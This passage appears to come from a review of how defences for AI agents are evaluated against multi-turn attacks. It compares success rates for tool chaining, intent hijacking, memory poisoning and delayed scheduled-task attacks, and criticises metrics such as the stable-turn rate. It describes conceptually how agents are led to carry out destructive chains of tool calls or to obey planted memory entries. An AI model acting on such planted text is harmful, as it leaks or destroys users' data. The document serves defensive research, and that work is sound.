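*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the same five families to test chemistry and materials agents. An attack succeeds if the agent releases a complete procedure for making a dangerous substance. Across four models, the ASR was 35.4% for memory poisoning, 32.3% for tool chaining, 29.2% for objective drifting, 21.1% for task injection and 18.2% for intent hijacking. Memory poisoning had the highest ASR here but the lowest average of the five families in AgentLAB. The two tests used different models and criteria, so neither order is a general ranking of how dangerous the families are.

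Together, the longer attacks succeeded in 24.6% of runs, compared with 28.9% for a single message that asked outright for the dangerous result. A test of long attacks should therefore also include short ones.

A test that leaves out an attack family can miss a weakness that the other families don't reveal. Gemini 3 Flash's ASR was between 3.1% and 10.4% for the direct request and for four of the long families, but 33.3% for memory poisoning. The memory poisoning figure comes from only 24 cases, eight of which succeeded, but it is still a clear reason to include that family.

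### How the mix of attacks decides which defence wins

Jiang and colleagues tested two defences against the user-side attacks. Self-Reminder adds safety reminders to the system prompt, and Llama-Guard is a separate model that screens prompts for harmful content. On GPT-5.1, Self-Reminder cut the attack success rate (ASR) for intent hijacking from 59.8% to 20.7%, while Llama-Guard cut it only to 55.4%. Llama-Guard worked better against tool chaining, lowering the ASR from 94.6% to 48.6%, compared with 75.7% for Self-Reminder.

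It makes sense that a safety reminder helps less when every request looks ordinary, because the model has no obviously harmful request to recognise. Llama-Guard's success against tool chaining is more surprising, because it also relies on finding something harmful in the prompts. In one published example, a step of the chain contains openly dangerous text under an innocent description, which a classifier might catch. A tester who relied on descriptions of the defences could easily have been wrong about which would work better.

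If h is the share of intent hijacking in a test and all other cases are tool chaining, the average ASR is

Self-Reminder: 20.7h + 75.7(1 − h)

Llama-Guard: 55.4h + 48.6(1 − h)

The two are equal when h is about 44%.

| Share of intent hijacking | Self-Reminder | Llama-Guard | Lower ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.7% | 55.4% | Self-Reminder |
| 75% | 34.5% | 53.7% | Self-Reminder |
| 50% | 48.2% | 52.0% | Self-Reminder |
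| 25% | 62.0% | 50.3% | Llama-Guard |
| 0% | 75.7% | 48.6% | Llama-Guard |

Both defences are the same in every row. The developer of either one could make it win by choosing the mix of attacks, without falsifying any results.

The reversal appears on all six models, so it is unlikely to be specific to GPT-5.1. But the break-even share varies from about 25% on Gemini 3 Flash to 51% on Qwen-3. With equal numbers of both attacks, Self-Reminder has the better average on five models, and Llama-Guard is slightly better on Qwen-3.

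### STAC: harmless steps, harmful result

Tool chaining had the highest ASR on every model in AgentLAB. Jiang and colleagues based it on Sequential Tool Attack Chaining. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) contains a benchmark of 483 such attacks, each a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last call does harm. In one case, the agent compresses a document, deletes the original to save space and later clears out old archives, so no copy survives.

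A planning model designs the chain, a second model runs it in the environment and repairs any step that fails, and a third writes matching user messages. The agent under test receives a ready-made history in which it seems to have completed the early steps, and the attacker then has up to three turns to obtain the final call. The attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average across eight agents, which rarely refused.

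The chain itself explains only part of the attack's high success rate. On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, but a single request for the final step still succeeded 72.8% of the time. The full attack also had more turns, so the chain may not account for the whole difference. In addition, the attacker knew the contents of the simulated environment. In a smaller test with real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to discover the contents, the attack succeeded 35.5% of the time.

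The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4.1 under different defences. The Reasoning defence tells the agent to weigh harms against benefits before each tool call, and the Summarization defence tells it to summarise what the user has been trying to achieve. Failure Modes gives the agent a list of mistakes to avoid. ToolShield adds written lessons from earlier attacks in the same environments.

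| Defence | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 3, attacker knows the defence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% | – |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 83.9% |
| Failure Modes | 85.1% | 91.7% | 93.2% | 83.2% |
| Summarization | 79.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% | 79.7% |
| Reasoning | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 75.6% | 78.1% | – |

Reasoning looks like the best defence by ten points after one turn, but ToolShield is ahead by almost nine by the third. The number of turns tested can therefore reverse a ranking even within one attack family.

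The last column seems to contradict the evidence that attackers do better when they know the defence. Li, He and colleagues gave the attacker the exact text of each defence prompt and told it to get around it, and the attacker's success rate fell by 7 to 10 points. They compared matching cases and found that the informed attacker had given up its best tactic, which was to let the harmless history lead naturally to the last step. Instead, it argued openly for an exception, for instance by calling the request hypothetical. This gave the agent new reasons to refuse or to carry out a safer version of the call.

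The result shows that this attacker made poor use of knowing the prompt. It doesn't show that publishing a defence makes the defence safer, because a competent attacker who knows the prompt can always ignore it and attack as before. The figure to report for Reasoning is therefore 86.7%, the higher of the two.

All these figures come from single runs, and the judge was the same model that planned the attacks, so small gaps between defences mean little.

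### MT-AgentRisk and ToolShield

AgentLAB and STAC use attacks designed for several turns from the start. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, instead took 365 harmful single-turn tasks and used a language model to spread each over an average of 3.2 turns. Each task in the resulting benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, keeps its original harmful goal, so the effect of spreading it over several turns is easier to see. The tasks use a browser, a terminal, a file system, a database and the note-taking service Notion.

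Across the models tested, the multi-turn versions raised the ASR by 16 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest increase, from about 45% to 72%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the smallest, at 8.8 points. Splitting the harmful intent across turns may not be the only cause. In a follow-up with 70 tasks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, inserting unrelated tasks between the harmful turns also raised the ASR, so a test of gradual attacks partly measures how well an agent keeps track of a long conversation.

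ToolShield, a defence from the same paper, has the agent test each new tool before using it. The agent reads the tool's documentation, invents risky test cases and tries them in a sandbox where it can do no damage. It then writes notes on what it learned, which are added to its context when it does real work. ToolShield cut the multi-turn attack success rate by 30 percentage points on average, and by 50 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 72% to 22%. With ToolShield, the Sonnet agent refused none of 170 harmless tasks and completed 94.1% of them, compared with 95.3% without it.

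ToolShield lowered the ASR on GPT-4.1 by only 15 points against STAC, even though its notes came from attacks in the same environments. Both the model and the attack differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of the attack family alone. It still shows why a developer should not assume that a result for one kind of multi-turn attack will hold for another.

Li, Yu and colleagues divide the attacks in MT-AgentRisk into four groups, according to whether they hide a harmful task behind an added layer or split it into parts, and whether they target files or the state of the system. The average ASRs for the four groups lie between 67.9% and 73.7%. With ToolShield, the agents refused at similar rates in all four, between 44.8% and 49.4%. Reporting these groups separately would therefore add little. The results for Self-Reminder and Llama-Guard, however, show that intent hijacking and tool chaining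 need to be reported separately.

### Delayed attacks have two stages

A delayed attack has to succeed twice. The agent must first store the attacker's text, and must later act on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that the memory system has to retrieve the entry in the later session, by which time the attacker can no longer intervene. The probability of success is therefore

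P(success) = P(stored) × P(acts later, given that it was stored)

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, measured the two stages separately in 101 attacks on a personal assistant. Some attacks take effect at once. Others add an entry to the agent's list of scheduled tasks, which it carries out when no user is present, or plant a note in long-term memory that takes effect when the user raises a related subject. The results for four of the five models show how much timing matters:

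| Agent's model | Immediate | Scheduled | Through memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9% | 10.0% | 22.2% |
| GLM-5 | 34.3% | 40.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.1% | 83.3% | 52.8% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 perform equally against immediate attacks but differently against delayed ones. Each result is based on only 30 to 36 attacks, so small differences could be due to chance.

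Once a scheduled task was on the list, the agents nearly always carried it out, about as often in the fifth later session as in the first. Xu and colleagues then added a general warning to the system prompt, telling the agent to treat stored text with caution. With GLM-5, the agent then stored 3.3% of scheduled attacks, down from 40.0%. With Qwen3-235B, it still stored almost all of them and acted on 86% of those, compared with 89% before. Two other defences that added text also mainly affected storage.

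A single end-to-end rate would hide this weakness. If Maria's assistant rejects most malicious entries but obeys any that get through, one mistake could leak her bank statements every month. Agents don't always obey the entries they store. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents stored 98% of planted entries on average across several memory systems, but only 60% took effect. A defence may work at either stage, so the test should report results for both.

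### Choosing and weighting the families

Testers should choose attack families by asking, for each of the product's channels, who can write to it, what they could gain, and whether an attack could take effect later. Maria's assistant reads strangers' mail and keeps notes, so its test needs one-shot injection, gradual attacks through several emails, and memory poisoning. The test can leave out attacks through other agents if the assistant never communicates with them. A test of a shop's customer-service agent also needs intent hijacking and tool chaining, because anyone can be its user.

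Published benchmarks often set the weights in other ways. Asif and colleagues run each of their 22 families in every scenario it fits, so the most widely applicable families have 176 runs each. They note that these counts do not reflect importance. In the chemistry benchmark, memory poisoning has 24 cases and task injection has 96 because only one of the four environments has a memory. *DefenseComposer* gives its six families equal weight, which is easy to understand but is still a choice. The 500-turn test by Jamshidi and colleagues also combines six families.

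Weak attacks also distort an average. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a jailbreak defence, found that some attack families did almost no harm even without it, and warns that overall rates therefore reflect the make-up of the benchmark as well as the quality of the defence. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed against a defence. If the tester adds 100 attacks that never work on any agent, the ASR falls from 40% to 20%, even though the defence has not changed.

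When a developer has some idea of how often each kind of attack occurs and how much damage it does, a weighted sum is useful:

expected harm = (frequency₁ × ASR₁ × damage₁) + (frequency₂ × ASR₂ × damage₂) + …

But past frequencies are a poor guide when the attacker can choose his method. If a defence stops one family, a determined attacker will switch to another, so the ASR of the family the defence handles worst matters more than the average. The tester should count only families that the attacker can use. For example, the stranger can email Maria's assistant, but he can't type requests in her place unless he takes over her account.

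AgentLAB's results for GPT-5.1 show how the two approaches can lead to different conclusions. Jiang and colleagues tested two defences against third-party attacks: repeating the user's request, and a detector for malicious instructions in tool results.

| Family | No defence | Repeated request | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective drifting | 73.7% | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| Task injection | 21.5% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
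| Memory poisoning | 51.3% | 27.0% | 38.5% |
| Equal-weight average | 48.8% | 26.3% | 16.4% |
| Weakest family | 73.7% | 31.0% | 38.5% |

The detector has the better average, but an attacker who can pick any of the three families does better against it than against the other defence, by using memory poisoning. The attack program had refined the planted memories to look harmless, and they may have got past the detector because they read like ordinary user preferences rather than instructions. If Maria's assistant had no long-term memory, the detector would be the better choice on both measures.

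The number of cases in each family should not depend on the family's weight. A rare but serious attack needs enough cases for a reliable result. If none of 24 cases succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 12%. It is better to test every relevant family thoroughly and apply the weights afterwards.

The test should also include attack families that the defence was not designed to stop. Yao and colleagues ran each defence only against attacks it could observe, which fairly tests whether it works as intended. But a company that uses the defence as its only protection also needs results for the other attacks, because it is exposed to them.

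For each attack family, a paper should give the number of cases, the turn limit, and the attack success rate with and without the defence. Readers can then weight the families to suit their own use, which a single average would not allow. For example, a company whose agent has no memory can leave out memory attacks, and one that serves the public can give more weight to malicious users.

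## What does a stable-turn rate show, and what does it hide?

The stable-turn rate is the share of turns that show neither a successful attack nor lasting corruption of the agent's context, so corruption can lower the rate even before it leads to a harmful action. For example, a stranger's email might get Maria's assistant to store a false note saying that her accountant has a new address. The assistant may use the note the next time Maria sends her accounts, but a test that ends that day and checks only whether a bank statement went out would record a failed attack. In June 2026, Jamshidi and colleagues reported a stable-turn rate of 99.6% for their own defence over 500 turns.

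### How GT-MCP works

The defence is called GT-MCP, short for Game-Theoretic Secure Model Context Protocol. It separates the validated context, which holds what the system has accepted so far, from new and untrusted material such as messages, retrieved documents and tool results. Three models (GPT-5.3, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1) read both, and each writes an answer. A program called the controller splits the answers into individual claims and gives each answer a trust score:

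trust = α × support + β × agreement − γ × drift

Support measures how well the answer's claims follow from those in the validated context. Agreement measures how closely the answer matches the other two answers. Drift measures how much the validated context would change if the controller accepted the answer. α, β and γ are weights. The controller picks the answer with the highest trust, and only that answer can change the validated context. If that answer's drift exceeds a threshold, the controller restores an earlier checkpoint, sets aside fragments with little support and puts back the rest. This repair step is called rollback.

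All three models read the same planted text, so their answers are not independent. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that an attacker controls at most one of the models, but a convincing email can mislead all three even if the attacker controls none of them. In their test, a simple majority vote among the models still let attacks succeed on 48 of 500 turns. The support and drift scores therefore have to stop the attacks that mislead two or three models.

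### The 500-turn test

Each run has 328 benign turns and 172 attack turns, which belong to six families.

| Attack family | Turns | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 30 | Puts instructions in the user's message |
| Retrieval poisoning | 40 | Plants text in documents that the system looks up |
| Tool-output injection | 30 | Falsifies the result of a tool call |
| Dormant trigger | 22 | Plants text that takes effect some turns later |
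| Trajectory steering | 30 | Shifts the task gradually over many turns |
| Agreement mimicry | 20 | Controls one model, which imitates the others while adding unsupported claims |

Jamshidi and colleagues state that they ran every method with ten random seeds, which would give 5,000 turns per method. They call a turn stable if no attack succeeds, the drift of the chosen answer stays below the rollback threshold, and no unsupported fragment enters the validated context and remains there. They also report the injection success rate (ISR), the share of all turns in which an attack succeeds. The last two columns of the table convert their percentages into turns per run.

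| Method | ISR | Stable-turn rate | Turns with a successful attack | Unstable turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 17.8% | 71.6% | 89 | 142 |
| Majority vote | 9.6% | 84.4% | 48 | 78 |
| Prompt filter | 7.4% | 86.8% | 37 | 66 |
| Retrieval defence | 5.8% | 90.2% | 29 | 49 |
| GT-MCP without the support score | 3.8% | 92.6% | 19 | 37 |
| GT-MCP without rollback | 1.6% | 96.8% | 8 | 16 |
| GT-MCP | 0.0% | 99.6% | 0 | 2 |

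Counting turns shows differences between the methods that a single success flag for the whole run would mostly have hidden. Attacks succeeded at least once against each of the first six methods, so all six would have failed by that measure, whether they let through 8 attacks or 89.

The stable-turn rate also reflects problems that the ISR doesn't count. The single model had 142 unstable turns, but an attack succeeded on only 89 of them. On the other 53, no attack reached its goal, but either something was wrong with the context or the answer would have changed it too much. The retrieval defence had 20 such turns.

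The version without rollback suggests that unstable turns matter because they can lead to more of them. Rollback acts only after an answer has exceeded the drift threshold, so it cannot prevent the first such answer, but switching it off raised the number of unstable turns from 2 to 16. The most likely explanation is that corruption left in the context caused later turns to become unstable, which a final success flag doesn't show. The evidence is thin, though, because the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

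### Dividing by all turns

The single model's ISR of 17.8% may understate how effective the attacks were, because most turns in the denominator contained no attack. If all 89 successes fell on turns that contained an attack, attacks succeeded on 52% of those turns.

A tester could make either rate look better by adding benign turns. The next table shows the same 172 attack turns, with the same number of successes, in an invented run of 5,000 turns.

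| Method | ISR as reported | Successes per attack turn | ISR with 5,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 17.8% | 52% | 1.8% |
| Majority vote | 9.6% | 28% | 1.0% |
| Prompt filter | 7.4% | 22% | 0.7% |
| Retrieval defence | 5.8% | 17% | 0.6% |

The undefended model's stable-turn rate would rise from 71.6% to 97.2%, although the model would be no safer. Even in the actual test, a system that failed on every attack turn but stayed stable on every benign one would score 65.6%. The useful range is therefore about 66% to 100%, and the undefended model's 71.6% is close to the bottom. The rate can fall below 65.6% only if benign turns also become unstable, for instance because of something the attacker planted earlier.

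Testers should still count the benign turns, because a note planted on turn 40 could make the assistant misdirect Maria's accounts on turn 90, when there is no attack. They should report failures on attack turns and on benign turns separately. Jamshidi and colleagues do this for drift in GT-MCP, where both unstable turns were attack turns, but not for the methods they compare it with. Dividing failures by all turns estimates how often a user will meet a failure if the mix of turns resembles real use, but few users would face attacks on a third of their turns.

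A per-turn success rate can also understate how often attacks succeed, because one attack can span many turns. An attacker who steers the agent for ten turns and succeeds only on the tenth has a success rate of 10% per turn and 100% per attack. The paper does not say how many attacks make up the 30 turns of trajectory steering, which could be three long attacks or thirty short ones. For gradual families, the rate per complete attack is the one to compare with the attack success rate (ASR) in other benchmarks.

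Other papers use the abbreviation ISR for different quantities. In *MIND* (2026), which proposes a defence for agent memory, it is the number of malicious records that get into memory divided by the number of attack queries. In *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) use it for the share of runs in which planted text reaches memory. Four of the five memory systems they tested had an ISR above 97% by that definition. This does not show that those systems are more vulnerable than an undefended model with 17.8%, because the agent may never act on the stored text.

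### A stable turn and a stable run

If each turn has an independent 0.4% chance of being unstable, the probability that all 500 turns are stable is

0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

About seven runs in eight would contain at least one unstable turn. This figure is only a rough guide, because it uses the baseline for independent tries and treats each turn as an independent try. Two unstable turns are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.05% to 1.4% per turn, so the chance of an entirely stable run could be anywhere from below 0.1% to 78%.

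Turns in one session are unlikely to be independent either, since a corrupted context makes the next failure more likely. Suppose two agents each have 20 unstable turns across ten runs, for a stable-turn rate of 99.6%. The first agent has two unstable turns in every run, while the second has all 20 in one run and none in the other nine. A company that has to investigate every incident would much prefer the second agent, but the stable-turn rate doesn't distinguish them.

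Yang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting both kinds of share. They give an agent a series of tasks, each in a fresh session, and plant one text in a tool result during the first. The attacker does nothing after that, so the text can affect later tasks only through the agent's memory. They report the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once after the first session, and the share of all later tasks in which it did so. The table shows the results for five memory systems with an agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna, before the planted texts were optimised.

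| Memory system | Runs affected | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 20.4% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 7.9% |

Letta looks safer than Graphiti by the first measure and about half as safe by the second. In Letta, the planted text took effect in fewer runs, but in those runs it tended to influence many tasks. This fits Letta's design, which supplies a core memory to every session. Runs with more tasks also count for more in the second column, so part of the difference could come from the length of the affected runs.

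The gap between the two measures can be much wider. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation and used optimised texts, Memora was affected in 5.3% of later tasks but in 45.2% of runs. Reporting only that nearly 95% of tasks were unaffected would leave out that almost half of the runs had at least one failure.

### Corruption that enters and corruption that stays

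The third condition for a stable turn can mean two things. Under Jamshidi and colleagues' definition, a turn is unstable if an unsupported fragment enters the validated context on that turn. In their list of metrics, a stable turn is one without persistent adversarial impact, so every later turn on which the fragment is still there could also count as unstable.

The stable-turn rate can vary greatly depending on which turns count as unstable. Suppose a false note enters the context on turn 40 of a 500-turn run and stays there until the end. If only the turn when the note enters counts as unstable, 499 of the 500 turns are stable, or 99.8%. If every turn with the note in the context counts as unstable, 39 are stable, or 7.8%.

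The published figures fit the first reading better. For the three versions of GT-MCP in the table above, the share of unstable turns equals the share with non-zero drift: 7.4% without the support score, 3.2% without rollback and 0.4% for the full system. The other two conditions therefore added no unstable turns. Perhaps every successful attack also caused drift, or the rate was just 100% minus the share of turns with drift. Either way, the stable-turn rate for these versions gives the same information as a count of turns with drift.

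Drift is a poor measure of lasting corruption because it compares the context after an answer with the context just before it. Once a false claim has entered the validated context, it becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison. An attacker who moves the agent a little on each turn may never cross the threshold, even if the context ends up far from where it started. The mathematical description of GT-MCP includes the distance from an ideal, uncorrupted context, which would detect this gradual change. But the paper does not explain how to obtain that ideal context in a real run, and it reports no results for the distance on its own.

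An ISR of zero also doesn't show that the two unstable turns were harmless. The definition of a successful attack includes persistent drift "without recovery", so an attack that triggers a rollback can count as failed. But in the published algorithm, the controller still returns the chosen answer after a rollback and repairs only the context. If that answer had revealed the contents of Maria's bank statement, repairing the context would not undo the leak. The methods without rollback could not benefit from this rule. It affects at most two turns here, so it does not explain GT-MCP's lead, but it would matter in a test with many rollbacks.

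### A yardstick from the defence itself

GT-MCP chooses answers partly for their low drift and is then scored on low drift. A majority vote or a prompt filter is not designed to minimise drift. The rollback threshold is also a GT-MCP setting, and the paper does not give its value. Raising it would make the controller intervene less often, so more turns could count as stable even though the defence had become less strict.

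A fairer test would use a measure that isn't part of any defence being tested. Testers know what text they planted, so they can search the agent's memory for it afterwards. Yang and colleagues do this with a judge model that also looks for reworded and partial copies. If testers must use a threshold, they can show how the result changes as the threshold varies. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) presents a training method for chat models that handle images and text. It counts a failure when a safety score drops below a cut-off, and reports that the method keeps its advantage at the other cut-offs it tries.

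The utility figures have a similar problem. AgentDojo's count completed tasks, but these come from a score that falls when the chosen answer looks risky or the context moves away from the ideal one. An assistant that refused every request in the same words would cause little drift and could do well on this score, and perhaps on the stable-turn rate too, without filling in Maria's calendar. GT-MCP's utility of −0.19 therefore does not show how much useful work it did.

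### Numbers that do not fit together

Jamshidi and colleagues define drift as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions, P and Q, which describe the topics in the context before and after an update. The divergence measures how far each distribution is from their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Since M is always at least half of P and half of Q, neither ratio can exceed 2, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. But the reported drift is 27.63 on the two unstable turns and averages 8.91 for the single model.

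The figure of 27.63 may come from a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares P directly with Q and becomes infinite if Q is zero where P is not. Programmers often prevent this by replacing zero with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹². Doing so here would set a ceiling of 27.63, the natural logarithm of 10¹², reached when the two distributions have nothing in common. This is only an inference, but the paper later describes Jensen–Shannon divergence as an alternative to its "operational drift score", which it does not define.

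If the explanation is right, drift worked more as an on/off signal than as a measure of degree. Both unstable turns had the same value, 27.63, and at least 95% of turns had a drift of zero. Jamshidi and colleagues see the lack of intermediate values as a sign that corruption did not build up gradually, but it could also mean that the score was too coarse to register small changes. Maria's context should shift a little whenever she changes subject, so a score that almost never moves is probably not sensitive enough to detect slow steering.

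Some of the summary statistics are also inconsistent. Two turns at 27.63 and 498 at zero have a standard deviation of about 1.74, but the paper reports 0.90. It lists GT-MCP's mean utility as −0.19, but elsewhere gives that figure as the median, and the averages for benign and attack turns imply a mean of about −0.30. The results cover 500 turns per method, although ten seeds would give 5,000, and no table shows how much the runs differed, so readers cannot tell whether the results come from one run or an average of ten. These problems do not change the ranking, since the retrieval defence's utility is far lower at −1.41, but they make small differences hard to rely on.

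### The same schedule for an adaptive attacker

In the threat model, the attacker chooses each text after seeing the earlier questions and answers. But Jamshidi and colleagues also state that every method faced the same queries, attack schedule and random seeds. An attacker who adapts would soon send different texts to the single model and to GT-MCP, because their answers differ.

The two statements can both be true if the schedule fixed only the timing and family of each attack and left the wording to the attacker. But the paper does not describe the program that wrote the attacks, how it used the agent's replies or whether it had information about how GT-MCP worked. If the texts were fixed, all methods faced the same attacks, so the comparison is fair in that sense, and GT-MCP did clearly better. No attacks succeeded against it, or two if recovered attacks count, compared with 29 against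 the retrieval defence. That would be a good result against fixed attacks, but it would not be evidence about an attacker who studies the controller and looks for claims that score well on support.

Results for each attack family would also help. The paper gives only an overall rate for the retrieval defence, which cleans up retrieved evidence and other context before the models answer. That defence may have stopped most of the 40 retrieval attacks while missing direct injection. For GT-MCP, the paper reports one unstable turn among attacks resembling direct injection and one among those resembling retrieval poisoning. That breakdown uses five groups instead of six and counts 24 turns of agreement mimicry, where the design has 20. The 30 steering turns may have been spread over the other groups.

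Jamshidi and colleagues address some of these concerns in their limitations section. They accept that support and agreement are only stand-ins for correct reasoning and can mislead when the validated context is incomplete or wrong. This limitation applies to the stable-turn rate as much as to the defence. They also say that longer use may reveal slow drift that 500 turns did not, and that attackers who control several models need more study. They do not discuss the denominator, the identical schedules or the impossible drift values in that section.

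### Time to first failure

Two runs can each have two unstable turns but reach the first one at very different points. If the first unstable turn is turn 5, everything the agent does afterwards may rest on a corrupted context, whereas by turn 480 most of the work is finished. Jamshidi and colleagues do not report the turns on which their two high-drift events occurred.

Talokar and colleagues used survival curves to count attack plans, and the curves work just as well for turns. *SaFeR-Steer* records the first turn on which a model's safety score falls too low, and treats conversations that stay safe for all ten turns as censored. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) does the same for chatbots pressed to abandon a correct answer over up to eight follow-up rounds. It keeps only conversations whose first answer was correct, so that each starts from a sound state. Agent testers should likewise check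 that the context is clean before the first attack.

For a 500-turn run, this requires only one extra number, the turn of the first failure. Evaluators should report it separately for context corruption and for successful attacks, because corruption usually comes first and a defender could still prevent harm in the turns between them.

### Duration of corruption

How long planted text stays active depends partly on its type. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) planted several types in conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, added unrelated turns and then checked whether the text still had an effect. False preferences and instructions were as effective after ten turns as at the start in all 10 trials. The false claim that Lyon is the capital of France had no effect in any of the 10 trials, because the model kept correcting it. The Qwen2.5-coder models did not correct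 such claims, so a tester cannot assume that false facts will lose their effect.

The same experiment showed that keyword matching can score answers wrongly. A program that searches for the word "Lyon" also finds it in "The capital is NOT Lyon", and so counts a correction as corruption. The researchers therefore used a language model as judge.

In agents with scheduled tasks, a malicious entry can do more damage the longer it stays. The personal assistant that Xu and colleagues tested runs its task list every 30 minutes by default, so a malicious entry that nobody notices for a day could run 48 times. Xu and colleagues also told the agents explicitly that they could inspect, question and delete their stored notes and tasks. Over five later sessions, the agents did not delete or correct any entry on their own initiative. A test should therefore not assume that an agent will correct its stored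 notes and tasks just because it can.

Stable turns need to be counted separately for stored corruption and harmful behaviour. In the test with a full memory, Yang and colleagues found planted text in Letta's memory in 96% of runs, but the text came up in only 8% of later tasks and the agent never acted on it in those tasks. Letta therefore scores very badly if a stable turn must have no planted text in memory, but perfectly if the turn only has to be free of harmful actions. Both results are useful because unused planted text may still take effect later.

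The stable-turn rate combines how often corruption occurs and how long it lasts. Barak Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapts a standard formula from reliability engineering to systems of several agents:

share of time in a sound state = U ÷ (U + D)

where U is the average time between a recovery and the next fault, and D is the average time to recover. Measured in turns, one bad turn after every 249 good ones gives 99.6%, and so do ten bad turns after every 2,490 good ones. The first agent fails ten times as often, while the second leaves an attacker ten turns in which to exploit each failure. Reporting U and D separately makes the difference visible.

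Barak Or's own results show that a summary figure can mislead. In 200 simulated runs, U was 6.73 seconds and D was 6.21 seconds. The paper subtracts D ÷ U from 1, gets 0.077 and concludes that the system spent about 8% of its time on recovery. The formula above gives 48% of the time in recovery and 52% in a sound state.

### Recovery

Few defences include a way to recover from an attack. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, counted 452 safeguards in the research literature and classed only two as recovery. GT-MCP's rollback is a rare example, and it is worth testing how well its repair works.

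The most basic check is whether all the planted text is gone. Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because agents write new entries based on old ones. When Yang and colleagues attacked A-MEM with optimised texts, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one entry created or rewritten after the original attack.

A repair can also remove too much. *MemSecBench* (2026) poisoned the memory of agents in 24 configurations and then tested repair. In 86.3% of the poisoned cases, the repair passed the test for removing malicious content, but only 62.5% passed the test for keeping harmless memories. An assistant that forgets the false address but also loses half of Maria's appointments has only partly recovered.

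GT-MCP's two rollbacks went back only two checkpoints each, but its controller also had a median of one fragment in quarantine per turn. At least 250 turns therefore had something in quarantine, while only 172 contained an attack. Either the controller quarantined material on at least 78 benign turns, or the figure includes fragments left over from earlier turns. Jamshidi and colleagues do not say which explanation is correct, or how many of the fragments were harmless.

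Recovery also takes time. *ElephantAgent* (2026) tests a defence that keeps verified snapshots of an agent's state. In ten trials, the defence always restored the latest checkpoint without the planted text, and the recovery command took a median of 1.80 seconds. But the command can run only after something has identified the step at which the attack entered. Barak Or's definition likewise measures recovery time from when the system detects a fault. A security test should measure it from when the false note enters memory. Otherwise, a two-second deletion would count as a fast recovery even if the assistant had already used the corrupted memory for three weeks.

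## How should a defence's cost to ordinary work be measured?

An assistant that refuses every request will never send Maria's bank statement to a stranger. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 0%, but it is useless. Real defences can come close to this. When Li and colleagues tested ten defences on the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn, CaMeL had an ASR of 0% on all four models but also completed 0% of the tasks. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent starts, but these tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more.

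A defence can impose at least five kinds of cost, and a single utility figure usually covers only one or two of them.

| Cost | What to count | Maria's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks left undone | Tasks completed with and without the defence when nobody attacks | Leaves her calendar empty on a normal morning |
| Tasks lost during an attack | Tasks completed while an attack is under way | Stops at the stranger's email and never reads the other three |
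| Refusals of permitted requests | Refusals of harmless requests that resemble attacks | Won't send the statement to her own accountant |
| Interruptions | Questions to the user per task | Asks her to approve every calendar entry |
| Time and money | Minutes and model fees per completed task | Takes ten minutes instead of one |

The PromptGuard2 filter shows why the first two costs need separate figures. With it, a GPT-4o agent completed 60.0% of AgentDyn's tasks when nobody attacked, but only 20.8% under attack. When the filter detects planted text, it discards the whole tool result, including information the agent needs for the task. The ASR does not measure this loss. In tests reported in *SIEVE* (2025), MELON and the paper's own defence had similar ASRs, 0.16% and 0.34%, but utility under attack was 43.76% with MELON and 86.43% with the paper's defence.

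### Tasks that only look complete

Suppose Maria's accountant writes that she must return a signed form by Friday, and Maria asks for a summary of her mail. A model trained to ignore instructions in mail may leave out the accountant's request, and Maria won't know anything is missing.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,168 cases to detect such omissions. In one case, the model has to list the universities in a text, and the testers have inserted a question asking which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the inserted question. A model that adds Stanford to its list has treated the question as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it. An ordinary ASR counts the last two as equally good.

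Two training defences cut the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B obeyed injected text from 49.1% to 0.7% with SecAlign and 1.9% with DefensiveTokens. But the share in which it ignored the text rose from 7.7% to 26.1% with SecAlign and 53.7% with DefensiveTokens. The two defences are almost equally secure by this measure, but DefensiveTokens loses about twice as much content.

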